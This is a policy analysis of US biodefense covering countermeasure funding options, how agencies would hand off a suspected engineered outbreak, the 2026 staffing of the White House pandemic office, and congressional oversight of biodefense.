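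The House Intelligence Committee can see the classified amounts and ask agencies to identify their biological work. Publishing the exact figure each year might help a foreign government notice a change in American priorities. The committee could instead disclose only whether funding rose or fell over several years, which would give voters some information without revealing much about any one program.

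### Ways to pay for countermeasures

Congress could return to the multiyear funding of the original Project BioShield, which would suit products that take many years to develop and have no buyer other than the government. Of the $308 million for pandemic influenza, $280 million already has no expiration date, and the administration wants the same terms for its reserve of drug ingredients. ASPR says such funding would make it easier to modify contracts and change priorities. Appropriators may dislike that flexibility because it would give them fewer chances to correct a bad decision. Congress may also be tempted to spend large unused balances on other purposes, as it did with money from the first BioShield fund.

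A single budget covering every agency's biodefense work would make duplication and gaps easier to find. ASPR's multiyear budget does this only partially, because it omits intelligence and the Pentagon's countermeasure programs. A combined budget would cost little to produce, although some of it would have to be classified. It would not move any money by itself, since separate appropriations subcommittees would still control each department's share.

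Under advance purchase, the government would pay only for results. It might promise $500 million for ten million courses of an antiviral drug that meets FDA standards, and pay nothing if every company failed. AI could make this approach more attractive by lowering the cost of design and letting more companies compete. But companies would want a high price for taking the risk, and small ones might run out of money before finishing the drug, so the government would probably still need to share development costs. It would also have to describe the product in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next pathogen will be.

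Multiyear funding seems best for laboratories, factories and early work on unknown threats, because these need steady support and have no single product to deliver. Advance purchase is better for the last stages of developing a well-defined product.

### Cost and waste

The most obvious objection is that the government will throw away much of what it buys. Vaccines expire, and a successful defense policy might mean that nobody ever uses them. The list of threats could also be wrong. Companies that sell only to the government have a strong reason to lobby for continued purchases.

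Some of this waste is avoidable. For common antibiotics, the government can pay a manufacturer to hold extra stock and sell the older supplies to hospitals before they expire. This doesn't work for a smallpox drug that hospitals never use. The government could buy fewer doses of such a drug and pay to keep a factory ready, but then it would have to wait for more doses in an emergency.

Supporters can reply that unused countermeasures are like fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house didn't burn down. The comparison is fair if the price is reasonable. Closing the gap in ASPR's estimate would cost about $11 billion a year from 2027 through 2029. If a severe pandemic would cost the country $10 trillion, that spending would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by about 0.11 percentage points, or by reducing the damage enough to save the same amount on average.

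Nobody can measure such a small change in risk directly, so the calculation does not prove the full amount is justified, but it does suggest that expired doses are weak evidence of waste. Congress could learn more from exercises that test how quickly a program can produce and deliver a countermeasure, and could then direct money to the slowest step.

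## Coordination across agencies and committees

Tests, vaccines and drugs are of limited use in an emergency if agencies can't agree on who decides how to use them. Nobody below the president can command all the agencies that would respond to a biological attack. The White House office that Congress created to coordinate them had one official when it reopened in 2026, and the administration has since put her in charge of the FDA. The national biodefense strategy dates from 2022. At least 18 congressional committees share oversight of biodefense.

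### A suspected attack, step by step

In a hypothetical outbreak, hospitals in one city admit 40 people with the same severe pneumonia within two days. The state health department investigates first and asks CDC for help. CDC identifies the pathogen and finds signs of genetic engineering.

Health officials now have to bring in the FBI. The FBI leads the criminal investigation while HHS continues to lead the federal medical response, and neither can give the other orders. Both need the same samples and want to interview the same patients. Doctors will want to warn other hospitals about what they have found, but investigators may want to keep it from a suspect. If health officials wait to call until they are certain, the FBI may lose evidence.

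The next hand-over is between HHS and the Department of Homeland Security. The health secretary can declare a public health emergency, but a large outbreak also disrupts transport, food supplies and policing. A 2003 presidential directive put the secretary of homeland security in charge of coordinating the federal response to domestic emergencies, which the department does mainly through FEMA, its disaster agency. In Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic, participants were unsure which federal agency was responsible for what.

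Responsibility for the federal COVID-19 response shifted twice in early 2020. The health secretary led the White House task force when it began in January, the vice president replaced him in February, and FEMA took over coordination from HHS in March. State officials therefore had to work out whom to call while infections were rising quickly.

The Pentagon normally supports civilian agencies. It can provide transport, laboratories and medical staff when another agency asks and the secretary of defense agrees, but its troops stay under military command. It can evidently also work as a partner when a job has one clear goal and plenty of money, as Operation Warp Speed did. HHS and the Pentagon ran that program jointly in 2020, and it helped companies develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines unusually fast.

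Intelligence agencies look for signs that a foreign government was involved. The Director of National Intelligence reports what they find but does not run the response. If investigators suspect someone used an AI model, the FBI will also need the developer's records, and the Commerce Department's AI center might test the model. These bodies could easily disagree about who was responsible. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024), the United States has no coordinated system for attribution with clear lines of decision-making.

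The president decides whether to retaliate. National Security Council staff and the director of the pandemic office can prepare options and bring departments together, but they don't have the authority to order a department to act. Presidents have often dealt with this by appointing a special coordinator after an outbreak has begun, as they did for Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox. The commission suggests that Congress ask what helped these coordinators succeed "when normal leadership structures failed." If the normal structures fail this often, the next president should probably choose a coordinator before an attack.

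### White House leadership in late 2026

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy through the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The Biden administration opened it the following summer to take over from the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams. AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023) describes its first director, retired Major General Paul Friedrichs, as the principal adviser on pandemic preparedness and response.

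The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. By mid-2025 all the staff from the Biden administration had left, and Gerald Parker, the Trump administration's appointee to lead the office, had resigned.

A team of about 30 people coordinated agencies on biological security at the end of Biden's term, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. The Trump administration cut the team, closed a health security unit at the National Security Council, and broke up parts of DHS and ODNI that handled biological threats. At times, nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

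The 2026 rebuilding started with two appointments. Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, came from HHS to lead the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse. NOTUS dates the appointments to early July, while The Jerusalem Post reports that the office reopened in the spring. In August, the White House was preparing an initiative on AI and biological risk that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official.

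Former officials who spoke to NOTUS considered Brenner and Idowu well qualified but thought two people were far too few. One said agencies sometimes need someone to "break the tie and say who's in charge." Another blamed staff turnover for the long delay in the administration's rules on dangerous research. It is hard to see how two people could manage several outbreaks and also plan for AI-enabled threats, although former officials may be inclined to defend the system they worked in. A White House spokesperson said Brenner was there to help with the "multiple ongoing outbreaks," which suggests that long-term planning was not her main task.

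On November 30, 2026, the administration made Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. It is unclear who now runs the pandemic office. If Brenner still does, she would be coordinating the agencies while leading one of them.

According to the White House, the National Security Council, Homeland Security Council and Domestic Policy Council handle pandemic preparedness together. This brings in both foreign and domestic policy staff, but it does not settle which council decides when they disagree. The 2022 presidential memorandum made the National Security Advisor responsible for coordination. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Marco Rubio as both National Security Advisor and secretary of state, so the person who is supposed to settle disputes between departments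 also runs one of them. It lists the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant.

Staff of the earlier office wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks and transferred it to the National Security Council when the office closed. A former official believed that the Trump administration had consulted the playbook but did not know how closely the administration was following it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) criticized the country's biodefense as "on-again/off-again." The office's staff has since fallen from 15 people to none, then risen to one.

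### The national strategy and GAO's findings

The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), which updated a 2018 version, appears to be the strategy in force. ASPR's *National Biodefense Strategy Goals* presents it and the 2022 memorandum as the government's current plan. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council was still urging President Trump to update the national strategies.

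The Biden administration published the strategy in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The strategy therefore predates the uplift trials, the developers' risk ratings and Anthropic's misuse report. The Trump administration has addressed AI and biology in other documents, including its AI Action Plan, the research policy and the screening policy. These cover particular risks but do not specify who would lead if someone used an AI model in an attack.

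The armed forces are updating their plans without waiting for a new national strategy. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* that the Army wants to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035. The Pentagon is also preparing an update to its Biodefense Posture Review, according to Tune. The Army is right to plan for infected troops, but military and civilian plans may rely on the same laboratories, drugs and medical staff, so a national strategy should settle who gets them first.

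GAO examined the 2018 strategy in February 2020, weeks before COVID-19 shut down much of the country. According to HSToday, GAO concluded that unclear decision-making processes, roles and responsibilities put the strategy's success at risk. It also criticized the limited guidance and methods for analyzing agencies' capabilities. Moving the lead from the health secretary to the National Security Advisor in 2022 addressed part of this criticism, at least formally.

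In 2021, GAO reported that the main biodefense agencies did not routinely work together to study the results of exercises and real incidents, so they could miss recurring problems. In January 2022, it added HHS's leadership in public health emergencies to its High-Risk List, which identifies the federal activities most in need of reform. GAO publishes the status of each recommendation online, so a committee can check which ones remain open before questioning an agency.

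### Who oversees what in Congress

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's 2024 hearing handbook proposes hearings on all 36 recommendations in its *National Blueprint*, with committees, witnesses and questions for each. The table shows some of its assignments, which are suggestions, not formal rules of jurisdiction.

| Topic | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| White House leadership and the national strategy | Oversight | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
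| Biodefense budget | Budget; Oversight | Budget; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Biological intelligence | Intelligence; Judiciary; Armed Services | Intelligence; Judiciary; Armed Services |
| Attribution | Intelligence; Judiciary; Armed Services; Foreign Affairs; Energy and Commerce | Intelligence; Judiciary; Armed Services; Foreign Relations; Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
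| Federal Select Agent Program | Energy and Commerce; Agriculture; Armed Services | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions; Agriculture; Armed Services |

The first nine recommendations involve 16 committees, eight in each chamber. The two appropriations committees share responsibility for all nine. The House Homeland Security Committee, which used to receive yearly briefings on the strategy, is not among the 16.

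The House Intelligence Committee appears in only two of the nine lists, those for biological intelligence and for attribution. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants open and closed hearings on biological intelligence because it believes that neither Congress nor the intelligence community has devoted as many resources to biological threats as to others. The commission does not suggest the House Intelligence Committee for hearings on the national strategy, so the members who know most about foreign weapons programs might have no part in judging whether the strategy fits the threat.

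A 2026 agreement between NIH and the Pentagon shows how a program may not fit clearly within one committee's jurisdiction. According to *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026), the agreement lets NIH pay the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense program to develop medical countermeasures. Media reports put the original proposal at $1.9 billion and the final amount at $700 million.

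Mauroni sees little need for the agreement because HHS and the Pentagon already had one for joint countermeasure research. He wants Congress to investigate. The health committees know NIH's research and the armed services committees know the Pentagon's program, so neither group could easily judge the whole exchange alone. The agreement could still be worthwhile if the Pentagon can develop the products faster.

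### A stronger lead in the executive branch

Friedrichs ran the existing White House office, which had to rely on persuasion. He and the other members of the CSIS working group want an office with influence over agencies' budgets. Their recommendations, as reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2026), would have the office give Congress an integrated investment plan, review countermeasure preparedness every year, oversee a strategy for medical supply chains, and coordinate response and recovery.

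Departments would be less likely to ignore the office's advice if its coordinator could recommend cutting their programs. The White House budget office has published a combined analysis of biodefense spending, but in 2024 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found that the analysis had not yet influenced spending decisions. Giving the coordinator a say over the president's budget request could change that.

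However, the pandemic office cannot use budget power if it has no staff. Congress could withhold part of the White House's funding until the office has a director and a minimum number of staff. A president might resent this condition but would find it harder to ignore than the current law.

The HHS biosecurity team that Sherwood-Randall proposes would also coordinate work across the government. It would be close to the scientists and health officials who do much of the work, and it might survive a change of president more easily than White House staff. But HHS can't tell the FBI or the Pentagon what to do. The 2018 strategy also relied on the health secretary to lead, and GAO found its decision-making unclear. An HHS team could manage routine work such as disease monitoring, while the White House settled disputes.

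The same report would name HHS, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security as joint leads for protecting the biotechnology industry. All three have relevant expertise, but unless they agree in advance which one companies should call, companies could face a problem like the one in 2020.

A new national strategy would help most if it set a rule for each hand-over between agencies, such as how soon health officials must call the FBI after finding signs of genetic engineering, and who combines the scientific and intelligence evidence on attribution. Deadlines would be useful, but the White House issued both its research policy and its screening policy many months late. Congress could require public notice of each missed deadline and testimony from the official responsible.

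### Options for Congress

A joint or select committee could follow a biological threat from the first intelligence warning to the delivery of vaccines. Its members could develop expertise, and one committee would be responsible if nobody asked an important question. The House tried a limited version with Wenstrup's coronavirus subcommittee, which could investigate but not approve legislation.

A new biodefense committee could easily become another body for agencies to brief, judging by the history of homeland security. The House created a committee for homeland security after the attacks of 2001 and made it permanent in 2005, but 88 committees and subcommittees still had some jurisdiction over it in 2024, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The Commission noted that most committees are unwilling to give up any jurisdiction.

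Regular joint hearings would be easier to arrange because no committee would lose power. The House Intelligence Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee could question the Director of National Intelligence and the health secretary together, first in public and then in a closed session for members and staff allowed to see the intelligence. If they gave different accounts of who leads on attribution, members would hear it immediately.

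The disadvantage is that a hearing produces nothing binding, so the committees would have to agree on follow-up questions, set deadlines for answers and write any needed changes into their own bills. Even so, two joint hearings a year seem a sensible start for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. They would require few resources and could show whether a select committee would justify a fight over jurisdiction.

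### The case against centralizing

Mauroni thinks many biodefense proposals ignore how the government already handles biological threats in favor of new ideas that "sound impressive but ultimately change nothing." A new office can take a year to hire staff, and existing agencies may spend that time defending their budgets. In his view, the country would gain more from adequately funding current programs and holding their managers accountable.

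A single plan may also suit some sectors badly, because a cattle farm, a hospital and an AI developer face different risks and need different rules. One strategy for all of them might set goals too vague to guide anyone. One participant in the CGSR workshop compared biotechnology with computing in 1975, just before personal computers spread. The workshop's report calls for several strategies tailored to different sectors.

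Centralizing also makes the system depend more on one office. When the White House pandemic office emptied in 2025, CDC and the FBI still had their own staff and legal powers. If those agencies had needed the office's approval to act, its loss could have done much more harm. A central office can spread one person's mistake, or a president's political preference, to every agency at once.

Overlap can be useful in Congress for the same reason. The House Intelligence Committee held its public panels on AI and biology in 2024, and a subcommittee of Energy and Commerce took up the subject in December 2025. If only one committee had been responsible, a chair with other interests could have ended public scrutiny.

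These are good reasons to leave laboratories, investigations and detailed planning with the agencies that know them, but much weaker reasons to leave disputes unsettled in an emergency. A ten-day argument between HHS and the Department of Homeland Security could use up all the time that early detection had saved. The White House can prevent some of these delays by naming in advance one official to settle disputes and a deputy who can step in, and by testing the arrangement in exercises that include AI developers.
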